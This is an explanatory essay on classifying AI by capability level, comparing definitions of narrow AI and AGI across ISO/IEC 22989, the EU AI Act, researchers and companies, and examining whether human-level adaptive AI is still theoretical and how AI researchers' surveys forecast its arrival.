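# Classifying AI by Capability Level, and Whether Human-Level Adaptive AI Is Still Theoretical

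## Background: what capability tiers classify, and three meanings of "theoretical"

A capability tier groups artificial intelligence (AI) systems by what they can do. The best-known scheme has three tiers. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem, a definition close to the wording used by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all mental tasks. Superintelligence would outperform every human across a wide range of tasks.

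IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, which was still online in September 2026, gives a typical account of the three tiers. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, often faster and better than a person, but cannot do others. AGI would apply earlier learning to new tasks in a different context, without people retraining the underlying model. Super AI would think and judge better than people, and IBM adds that it would have emotions, needs and desires of its own. The explainer puts ChatGPT in the narrow tier because it counts text chat as a single task.

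That placement is hard to defend now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred independent experts, covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio, or operate a computer, and that do not specialise in one function. These systems are too broad for the narrow tier, but breadth alone does not make them as capable as people. The report also describes their abilities as "jagged", because they get excellent results on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. "General AI" is a looser name for systems with this kind of range. Calling a system AGI is a stronger claim, and how much stronger depends on the definition used.

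### Weak AI, strong AI and the origin of "AGI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). By weak AI he meant the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, for instance to state and test psychological hypotheses more exactly. Strong AI was the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with the Chinese room thought experiment. Many explainers, including IBM's, instead use "strong AI" as another name for AGI and "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI.

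In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a story in Chinese, questions about it, and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. The person doesn't know that the symbols are a story and questions, but follows the rules and hands symbols back. If the rules are good enough, these answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even though the person understands nothing of the story. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this person does, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

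One reply, which Searle credits to Berkeley, is that the person is only a component, and that the whole system of person, rule book and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work mentally, and still not understand Chinese. A defender can then propose that a second subsystem inside the person understands it. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the subsystem is that the answers are right.

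People who classify AI by capability don't need to settle that dispute. Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so no test of ability could tell the two apart. Strong AI in his sense therefore cannot be a capability tier, and someone who accepts his whole argument can still assign the room to a tier based on its answers.

The term AGI is newer. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace people almost anywhere in industry or war, in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious as long as they could do this work.

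The term did not spread from there. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to about 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, puts it in 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but the editors objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed unfairly dismissive of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and that Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning in philosophy.

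The book described AGI as able to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems it did not know about at its creation. The early idea of AGI therefore included learning, along with "autonomous self-control", which is distinct from ability.

### Capability, autonomy, danger and inner experience

*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) describes how far the term “AGI” has drifted from its original meaning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who use the term now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

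Capability combines generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance, how well it does a task, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic but has almost no generality. The first large language models had wide generality but could barely produce coherent text. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built their Levels of AGI scale on these two dimensions. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, discuss risk separately, and do not require consciousness.

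The chess program Stockfish shows how widely these ratings can differ for a single system. Morris and colleagues put it in their highest performance band, for systems that outperform all humans, but classify it as narrow because it only plays chess. Its autonomy depends on how people use it. A student who trains with a chess program is collaborating with it, which is about halfway up Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale. If someone connects the same program to an online account and lets it play unsupervised, its autonomy rises but its capability stays the same. Either use poses almost no danger, since a bad move only loses a game. Stockfish's ability to beat every grandmaster is not evidence that it has inner experience.

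A system with much weaker performance can be far more dangerous. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Autonomy adds a separate risk, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm when an AI agent acts with little oversight. But a high tier does not require high autonomy. Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" greater autonomy, and that designers and users choose how much to allow. They leave consciousness out of the tiers partly because scientists have no agreed method of detecting it in a machine.

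### Four ways a model can adapt

IBM's description of AGI requires the ability to do new tasks without retraining, and the 2000s book's description requires the ability to learn after creation. To judge whether a system meets either requirement, we need to know what can change its behaviour. A present-day AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights.

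Before a model is released, training adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes on very large amounts of data. Developers may train the model again for a later version, and each round can damage what the model learned in earlier rounds, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys results in which models lost some of their general ability, instruction-following and safety behaviour as they were trained on one new task after another.

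In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A user puts a few worked examples or a style guide into the input, and the model immediately follows the pattern for as long as the text stays there. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time, limits how much the model can learn this way.

Stored notes make such lessons last. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that repairs programs, uses the feedback to revise a written "skill", saves it, and retrieves it when a similar job comes up. The model stays frozen. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent of this type, built on Mistral Large, learned from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. It succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved information from a fixed store. Notes can also mislead an agent. For example,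 a repair rule that suits one type of bug may turn up in the instructions for another.

Updating a model's weights during use continues its training after deployment. What the model learns this way takes up no space in the context window, but the updates take a lot of compute, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at later ones.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared several of these routes in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in one code library, writing programs that work with one suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one database. The agent met the tasks one after another, and the researchers scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain came from earlier tasks.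 Without adaptation, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Replaying its own past attempts in the context raised that to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised it to 51.6%. With replay alone, the agent often skipped inspecting the current problem or checking its answer, and the weight updates partly restored both steps. The researchers call replay in-context learning, but it also resembles stored notes, because something outside the model has to save the attempts. Because the tasks within each environment were closely related, the results are good evidence that an agent can learn a particular workplace, but weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar subject.

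Longer thinking is not adaptation in this sense. Hou and colleagues require the change to persist, and searching through many candidate answers can improve the reply to one query but usually leaves the system unchanged. Continual learning is learning that happens during use and lasts. Researchers used to assume that it required changing the model's weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can learn through memory instead, but acknowledges that a growing memory leads to irrelevant retrievals, polluted entries and lessons that do harm when the tasks change.

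### The model and the system around it

If the agent with the frozen model learned anything, it did so through changes to the system, because the model stayed the same. A system is what people actually use: the model together with its standing instructions, tools, memory and any other models it can call on.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose its parts, the parts may be hard to separate, and a result for the bare model would be a poor guide to how the product performs. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it (the "harness"), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Still, testing the bare model is worse for anyone who has to classify a product. A tier belongs to a particular model in a particular setup, so a claim about the model alone is incomplete.

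### Three senses of "theoretical"

In its explainer, IBM calls narrow AI the only type that exists today and adds, "Any other form of AI is theoretical." The University of Nevada, Las Vegas adapts IBM's scheme in *What is AI?*, with a table that labels narrow AI "practical" and the other two tiers "theoretical." Syracuse University also calls general AI a theoretical concept. The word "theoretical" can refer to three different claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

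"Theoretical" can mean that nobody has yet built a system that belongs in the tier. Test results for a system, compared with a definition of the tier, are evidence for or against this claim, and one system that clearly meets the definition refutes it. Such claims need a date. Morris and colleagues assessed the public systems of 2023 and marked every general tier from "Competent" upward as "not yet achieved". In September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler reported in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because they took generality as the key property. Morris and colleagues objected that breadth without reliable performance is not enough, so the two sides could agree on every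 test score and still disagree about whether any system belongs in the tier.

"Theoretical" can mean that no agreed test could show that a system is in the tier. Burnell and colleagues start from this complaint, and Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, leaving open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. Brockman, at the same launch, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The relevant evidence is whether separate teams testing the same system would choose the same tasks, human comparison and pass mark. If they would not, a higher score does not settle the question. Goertzel (2014), however, thought that testing for the human level might be relatively straightforward and that partial progress was harder to measure. His example tests were the Turing test (whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation) and a robot graduating from university. The Turing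 test is now a much less convincing example. Morris and colleagues note that language models pass some versions of it, and they conclude that passing is not enough.

"Theoretical" can also mean that nothing could ever be in the tier. This requires an argument from principle, since past failures cannot establish it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. This is a good argument against a system that excels at everything, but a weaker one against a tier that requires only matching people, who face the same trade-offs. Goertzel similarly concedes that no real intelligence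 is totally general, but adds that some are more general than others. Searle's Chinese room argument is also one of principle, but it is about understanding, and the room would pass the test.

### The order of the work

Someone placing a system in a tier, or checking another person's placement, can follow these steps in order. The middle steps come from the protocol that Burnell and colleagues propose.

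1. Choose a definition and a scale, and state whose they are. Where a law or a contract sets the tier, it also sets the definition.
2. Pin down the system: the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
3. Choose the people to compare it with, and give them the same tasks under the same conditions, tools included.
4. Score each ability separately, on tasks the system has not met before. Repeat the runs, because the same system can do well and badly on the same task, and keep the weak scores visible beside the strong ones.
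5. Test adaptation by itself, recording which of the four routes produced any improvement and whether the improvement lasted.
6. Set the results against the threshold in the definition. If someone objects that the tier is theoretical, find out which of the three claims they are making before answering it.

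## Reading the definitions in standards and law

Official definitions come first because a contract or regulation may already specify which one applies. The main international vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989. The European standards bodies approved the text as a European standard "without any modification", according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Standards are voluntary, so the vocabulary is binding only where a law or contract adopts it.

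### General AI, narrow AI and Note 2

Entry 3.1.14 uses "general AI", "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as names for a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". ISO/IEC don't specify a number of tasks, a passing score or a comparison with people. They define performance only as a "measurable result", so whoever applies the entry has to decide what is satisfactory, and a hospital may need a better chatbot than a shop does.

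Entry 3.1.24 ties narrow AI to defined tasks and a specific problem, so Stockfish clearly fits. Some systems are harder to place because they do many different tasks within one field. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counts AI that does a wide variety of tasks within structural biology as general-purpose. The ISO/IEC entries could support classifying such a system as narrow or general, since it has a broad range of tasks but a single subject.

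The definition of general AI has two notes, the first of which only points to narrow AI for comparison. Note 2 adds that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform "all tasks that a human can perform". This is far more demanding than the main entry, and more demanding even than matching people across all mental tasks, because the standard's definition of a task includes physical actions, such as moving through a space. Read literally, Note 2 rules out any system that cannot act physically, however well it reasons. It is also unclear whether "a human" means one typical person or any human. The second reading requires much more, since the system would have to do everything that surgeons, plumbers and violinists do between them.

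Note 2 describes how people use the term and does not replace the definition above it. A company that advertises "AGI as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" is therefore making the weaker claim in the definition, but a buyer could easily take it for the stronger one in Note 2.

Clause 5.2, "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI", treats the strong–weak distinction as a matter for philosophers and the general–narrow distinction as more useful to practitioners. It classes the AI systems of its time as narrow and leaves open whether general AI will ever be technically feasible.

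That assessment fits badly with the main entry. When the standard came out in July 2022, GPT-3 was two years old and could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code. People could reasonably disagree about whether it did these things satisfactorily, but it was odd to doubt that any system ever would. The doubt makes more sense if the drafters had the stronger meaning of AGI in mind. Either way, clause 5.2 contains a judgement about the systems of 2022, so quoting it today does not show that current systems are narrow.

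### Learning and autonomy as separate entries

An AI system doesn't have to learn after release to count as general or narrow AI. ISO/IEC define continuous learning, also called continual or lifelong learning, in entry 3.1.9 as "incremental training of an AI system" that continues while the system is in operation. A model with frozen weights can therefore be general AI, and a narrow spam filter that retrains every night on users' reports is a continuous learner.

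In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, training means setting or improving a model's parameters, which for a neural network are mainly its weights. An agent that keeps the same weights but saves notes on its mistakes would probably not qualify as doing "continuous learning", even if the notes improved its work for months. Many researchers would now call that continual learning. A buyer who wants a product that learns on the job would do better to specify the improvement they expect than to ask for "continuous learning" in the ISO/IEC sense.

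The standard's definition of autonomy, in entry 3.1.5, is unusually strict. An autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain without outside intervention, control or oversight. A coding agent that works alone overnight on an assigned job does not meet this definition unless it could also change the job. ISO/IEC would call it automated, meaning that it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The standard also defines an AI agent as an automated entity. Many products sold as "autonomous agents" are therefore not autonomous in this sense.

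### What the amendments change

ISO/IEC wrote the standard before ChatGPT existed. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds entries for generative AI terms, including large language models, prompts, transformers and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant text to help it answer. It also defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains".

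The draft does not change the entry for general AI or clause 5.2. If ISO/IEC publish it in this form, the standard will define models that can perform a wide range of tasks and still class current AI as narrow. National bodies finished voting on the draft in November 2025. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), had aimed to publish it on 26 October 2026, but the catalogue entry for the European version gives March 2027. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information* (2022) explains that a separate correction in December 2025 fixed the French translation. That correction did not alter the English definitions.

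The committee has no near-term plans to standardise AGI itself. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), one working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" among its plans for five or more years ahead. Another places a specification for testing systems with continuous learning in the same period, although it expects to work on testing systems without continuous learning within 36 months. If AGI is considered theoretical because there is no agreed test for it, an international standard will probably not change that this decade.

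### "May exhibit adaptiveness": the EU and OECD definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The revised definition covers machine-based systems that work out from their input what to produce, for instance a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision, where the result can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment".

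Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is almost the same but moves both properties into the main sentence. An AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition confirm this, so a system that never changes after release can still be an AI system under the Act.

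A system can count as adaptive with only a limited ability to learn. The Act's recitals describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change during use. The OECD's explanatory memorandum gives as examples speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice and a music service that learns a listener's taste. Both are narrow AI, so the term "adaptive AI" in a legal or policy document does not imply human-level ability.

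The AI Act also defines autonomy differently, as a matter of degree, with some independence from human involvement being enough. The coding agent left to work overnight has a good deal of autonomy under EU law and none under ISO/IEC 22989. Even where the two texts are most alike, ISO/IEC 22989 refers to varying levels of *automation* and the Act to varying levels of *autonomy*.

Breadth enters the AI Act through another term. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever way its provider puts it on the market. This is close to ISO/IEC's general AI, with "competently" in place of "satisfactory", and again without a comparison with people. The Commission's guidance for providers gives examples of models that fall outside the definition, including one trained only to transcribe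 speech, even if the training used a lot of computing power. (The Act does use a computing threshold to pick out the general-purpose models that it presumes to pose "systemic risk".)

The general-purpose tier is not theoretical, since companies already have legal duties because their models are in it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise found that several existing models and systems met its definition of general-purpose AI. The interim edition had called general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than AGI. The term "general-purpose" in a statute is not an official finding that AGI exists.

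The term "AI system" also needs careful reading, because its definition varies even among ISO documents. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a study of automated driving, found that ISO/IEC 22989 uses broad concepts similar to the EU's, while ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, restricts the term to items or elements that use one or more AI models.

### National laws and official glossaries

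South Korea's AI law, as translated in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), defines artificial intelligence as electronically reproducing human mental abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. The definition sets no level for any of these abilities and does not require one system to have them all, so it is not a definition of AGI, although it sounds like one. The law also defines AI systems as having "various levels of autonomy and adaptability", much as the OECD does.

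Many official documents do not define broad AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or one of its subtypes across seventeen jurisdictions. "Generative AI" was the defined term in 27 of them and "general-purpose AI" in only eight. Most definitions described what a model produces, such as text or images, and few captured its generality. Among the documents that imposed provisions on this kind of AI, 58 percent did not define it. Only five of twenty binding documents included a definition, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones.

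A definition based on outputs is a poor guide to capability. A program that only draws company logos counts as generative AI, and so does a model that can draft a contract, debug software and explain a proof.

Later US laws and orders often borrow two federal definitions of AI, neither of which includes an AGI tier. Congress passed one in the defence authorisation act for 2019 and the other in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The 2019 definition includes systems that can learn from experience, but this is only one of several ways to qualify as AI.

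American officials had defined AGI earlier. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House described general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2017 that never became law, reused much of this wording and extended the comparison to emotional and social behaviour. The UK Parliament's science office also defines AGI in its glossary as a theoretical form of AI.

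Taken literally, a definition that includes the words "notional future" excludes every existing system, whatever its test results, because an existing system is neither notional nor in the future. The sensible way to use such a definition is to set those words aside, test the system against the rest, and read "notional" as a description of the state of AI at the time of writing.

### DARPA's three waves

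Government presentations often use a scheme from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that divides AI into waves. John Launchbury, then head of the agency's information technology office, set it out in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The waves describe how engineers build systems as well as what the systems can do.

In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules, and a program reasons with them. Tax software, for example, can work through complicated cases but cannot learn. In the second wave, statistical learning, engineers train models on large amounts of data. Launchbury thought these models were good at classifying and predicting but had little ability to reason and no grasp of context. The third wave, contextual adaptation, was still to come. Its systems would build models of how things in the world work and use them to explain their decisions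 and handle new situations.

In Launchbury's examples, a second-wave program labels a picture as a cat because that label gets the highest probability, while a third-wave system could point to the fur, whiskers and claws. A third-wave system might also learn to recognise handwritten characters from one or two examples, instead of the tens of thousands a second-wave program needs. In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on research towards third-wave systems.

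Current models can do much of what Launchbury described. They can name the features that identify a cat, and they pick up new patterns from a few examples in the context window. The agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested also adapted to its workplace by replaying its own earlier attempts. But developers reached this point mostly by scaling up second-wave training, and a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that produced its answer. People who define the third wave by behaviour can therefore say it has largely arrived, while those who define it by explicit explanatory models inside the system can still say it has not.

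Even fully developed third-wave AI would not have to be human-level. A system that adapted well to changing conditions in a single factory would fit Launchbury's description and still be narrow AI.

### Hintze's four types

In *Understanding the four types of AI*, published in The Conversation in 2016, Arend Hintze, then a researcher at Michigan State University, set out a scheme that is common in teaching. His first type is the reactive machine, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which chose moves from the position on the board and had no memory of past games. His second type, the limited-memory system, can use information from the recent past. A self-driving car tracks the speed and direction of nearby cars, but Hintze noted that it did not save these observations as experience to learn from later.

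Hintze placed theory-of-mind and self-aware machines in the future. Theory-of-mind machines would represent the thoughts, feelings and expectations of others and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Self-aware machines would also represent themselves, an ability Hintze connected with consciousness.

Hintze's line between built and unbuilt types of AI is now in the wrong place. Agents that save lessons and use them weeks later have the lasting experience that his cars lacked, but his scheme has no type for them between limited memory and theory of mind. There is also evidence of theory-of-mind ability, at least in behaviour. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, although it had trouble detecting social blunders. Ullman (2023) had shown that small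 changes to such puzzles could make an earlier model fail, which suggested that it relied on familiar patterns. That is a good reason to vary the tests, but it doesn't justify still classifying all theory-of-mind AI as unbuilt.

A model can describe its own limits and predict some of its own mistakes, so it represents itself to a modest degree. If the self-aware type of AI also requires consciousness, it does not belong on a capability scale.

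### One model under each definition

Suppose someone has to classify GPT-6 Astra. When it launched, Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". Like other frontier models, it answers questions, writes and fixes software, and works with documents across many subjects. Assume its weights stay fixed between releases and its users set its goals.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | What decides the answer |
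|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: narrow AI | No | Its uses are not limited to one specific problem |
| ISO/IEC: general AI, main entry | Yes | It does a broad range of tasks well enough for ordinary use |
| ISO/IEC: AGI in the stronger sense of Note 2 | Open | Whether physical tasks count, which human is meant, and how it does on the remaining tasks |
| ISO/IEC: continuous learning | No | Its weights do not change during use |
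| ISO/IEC: autonomy | No | It works towards goals that users give it |
| OECD and EU AI Act: AI system | Yes | It infers outputs from inputs; adaptiveness is optional |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | Yes | It is competent at many distinct tasks |
| White House (2016): general AI | Open | Whether it matches a person across the full range of cognitive tasks |
| DARPA: third wave | Largely, by behaviour | Whether the wave also requires explicit explanatory models |
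| Hintze: theory of mind | Arguably | Whether passing varied tests is enough |
| Hintze: self-aware | Unknown | There is no agreed test for consciousness |

The "yes" for general AI depends on the word "satisfactory". The entry does not require reliability at every task, and people already rely on models of this kind for programming, translation, research and office work. A critic could object that a model which still makes basic mistakes is not satisfactory, and for some uses that is right. But the critic would have to set a standard so high that it amounted to a different definition to exclude the model from the category.

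Whether the model meets the stronger sense remains open. If physical tasks count, the model fails without a robot body, however well it reasons. If only mental tasks count, the answer depends on which people it has to match and how consistently, and the standard specifies neither.

AGI has existed for some time under the main definition in ISO/IEC 22989, but it may not exist in the sense given in Note 2. Two people can therefore cite the same page and disagree about whether AGI is theoretical. Anyone who calls it theoretical based on Note 2 should cite the note.

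## Choosing among researchers' and companies' definitions, and what the choice does to forecasts

When no law, standard or contract fixes the definition of AGI, whoever classifies a system has to choose among the many that researchers and company leaders have proposed. Some definitions are based on mental tasks, and others on paid work, long projects or the range of things a system can do. The choice can change a forecast by decades.

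### What each definition counts

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is close to the everyday idea of human-level AI, and because it covers only cognitive tasks, slow progress in robotics doesn't affect whether a machine meets it. Morris and colleagues raise the usual objection that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that outperforming randomly selected people means little, because employers hire specialists. A model that drafts a better contract than the average adult could still be worse at it than every practising lawyer.

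In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of suggesting something to measure, since people already put prices on work. But "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and some abilities have no clear price. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, though they grant that both may show up indirectly, in book sales or in a chief executive's success. They also object that a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it. A program that could do an auditor's whole job might still earn nothing because the law requires a human signature. The charter also requires autonomy, so a system that did superb work but needed a person to approve each step might not qualify.

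The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses "AGI" for any intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. The emphasis on reliability is useful because a bookkeeper who invents one invoice in fifty is not competent, however good the other forty-nine are. Marcus also proposed five tests:

- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
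- writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form

Morris and colleagues welcome the tests. They think failing some of them may show that a system is not AGI, but passing all five might not show that it is.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. In his "Modern Turing Test", an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1,000,000. A project of that length exposes weaknesses that short exam questions don't reveal, such as losing track of a plan or failing to recover from a mistake. But profit is a narrow measure of ability, and Morris and colleagues warn that a system pursuing only profit could behave harmfully. Some systems could also pass by luck if enough of them made wild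 bets with their $100,000.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define AGI by breadth alone. In 2023 they pointed out that language models could discuss a wide range of subjects, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up tasks from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system access to an open-ended set of other tasks. Defining AGI by breadth captures a real difference between chatbots and chess programs, but it sets no standard of performance. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects instead that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

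Some company leaders avoid the term AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which he summarises as "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". His 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do remotely at a computer, and runs as millions of copies. This standard is well above matching an ordinary worker, and the number of copies depends on computing capacity as much as on the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire for almost any remote job. This is easier to picture than AGI, but it leaves out manual work.

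### Deployment, physical skill and new learning

These definitions also differ in three requirements that people often assume without stating.

| Definition | Does it require real-world use? | Does it require physical skill? | Does it require new learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel: cognitive tasks | No | No | Implied, because people can typically learn |
| OpenAI's charter: economically valuable work | Disputed | Probably not | Not stated |
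| Marcus: flexibility and reliability | No | Only for the cooking test | Yes, as part of flexibility |
| Suleyman: long real-world tasks | Yes, in the money test | No | Not stated |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | No | No | Only from examples in the input |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" | No | No, although it could operate equipment remotely | Not stated |

The entry on physical skill for OpenAI is uncertain because much valuable work is manual. Morris and colleagues infer that the company did not mean to include robots, since it closed its robotics division in 2021, but anyone who reads its charter literally could disagree.

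Morris and colleagues would drop the first two requirements and keep the third. They think a demonstration of ability should be enough, because requiring deployment brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the technology. They think physical skill makes a system more general but isn't essential. They do require the ability to learn new tasks, as does the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who defines AGI by the range of tasks a system can learn. An AI office worker might be excellent on its first day and have learned nothing about the office a year later. It could meet OpenAI's definition if its first-day skills were broad enough, but it would struggle to meet Marcus's.

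### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Forecasters need a definition because without one nobody can check whether they were right. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". The report routinely grades its past predictions, and it scored the previous year's ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the AGI prediction comes with no definition, so it's unclear how anyone will grade it.

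A precise definition doesn't remove the difficulty, as a survey of AI researchers shows. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of the question about human-level AI.

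One version, with 1,714 answers, was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents to both were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

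The combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast reached the same probabilities in 2037 and 2116. AI Impacts had found a similar gap in its earlier surveys, starting with the one of 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
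|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The survey team calculated the 2047 figure from an average of researchers' forecasts, so it is not quite the median answer, as people often call it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. The result could be 2047 even if few respondents had that year in mind. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that for the years 2080 and 2100, the forecasts about occupations split into two groups, one near 0 percent and the other near 100 percent. The 2116 figure for occupations is therefore a midpoint between people who strongly disagree.

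The gap of roughly 70 years is hard to defend logically. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and should be at least as likely by any given year. Yet respondents expected it to arrive later. The survey team assigned the versions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap, and the cause must lie mainly in the questions.

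Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they describe two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents expected a very long disruption. Also, before answering the question about occupations, respondents gave automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing specific jobs, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further away than just reading the words "every task" does.

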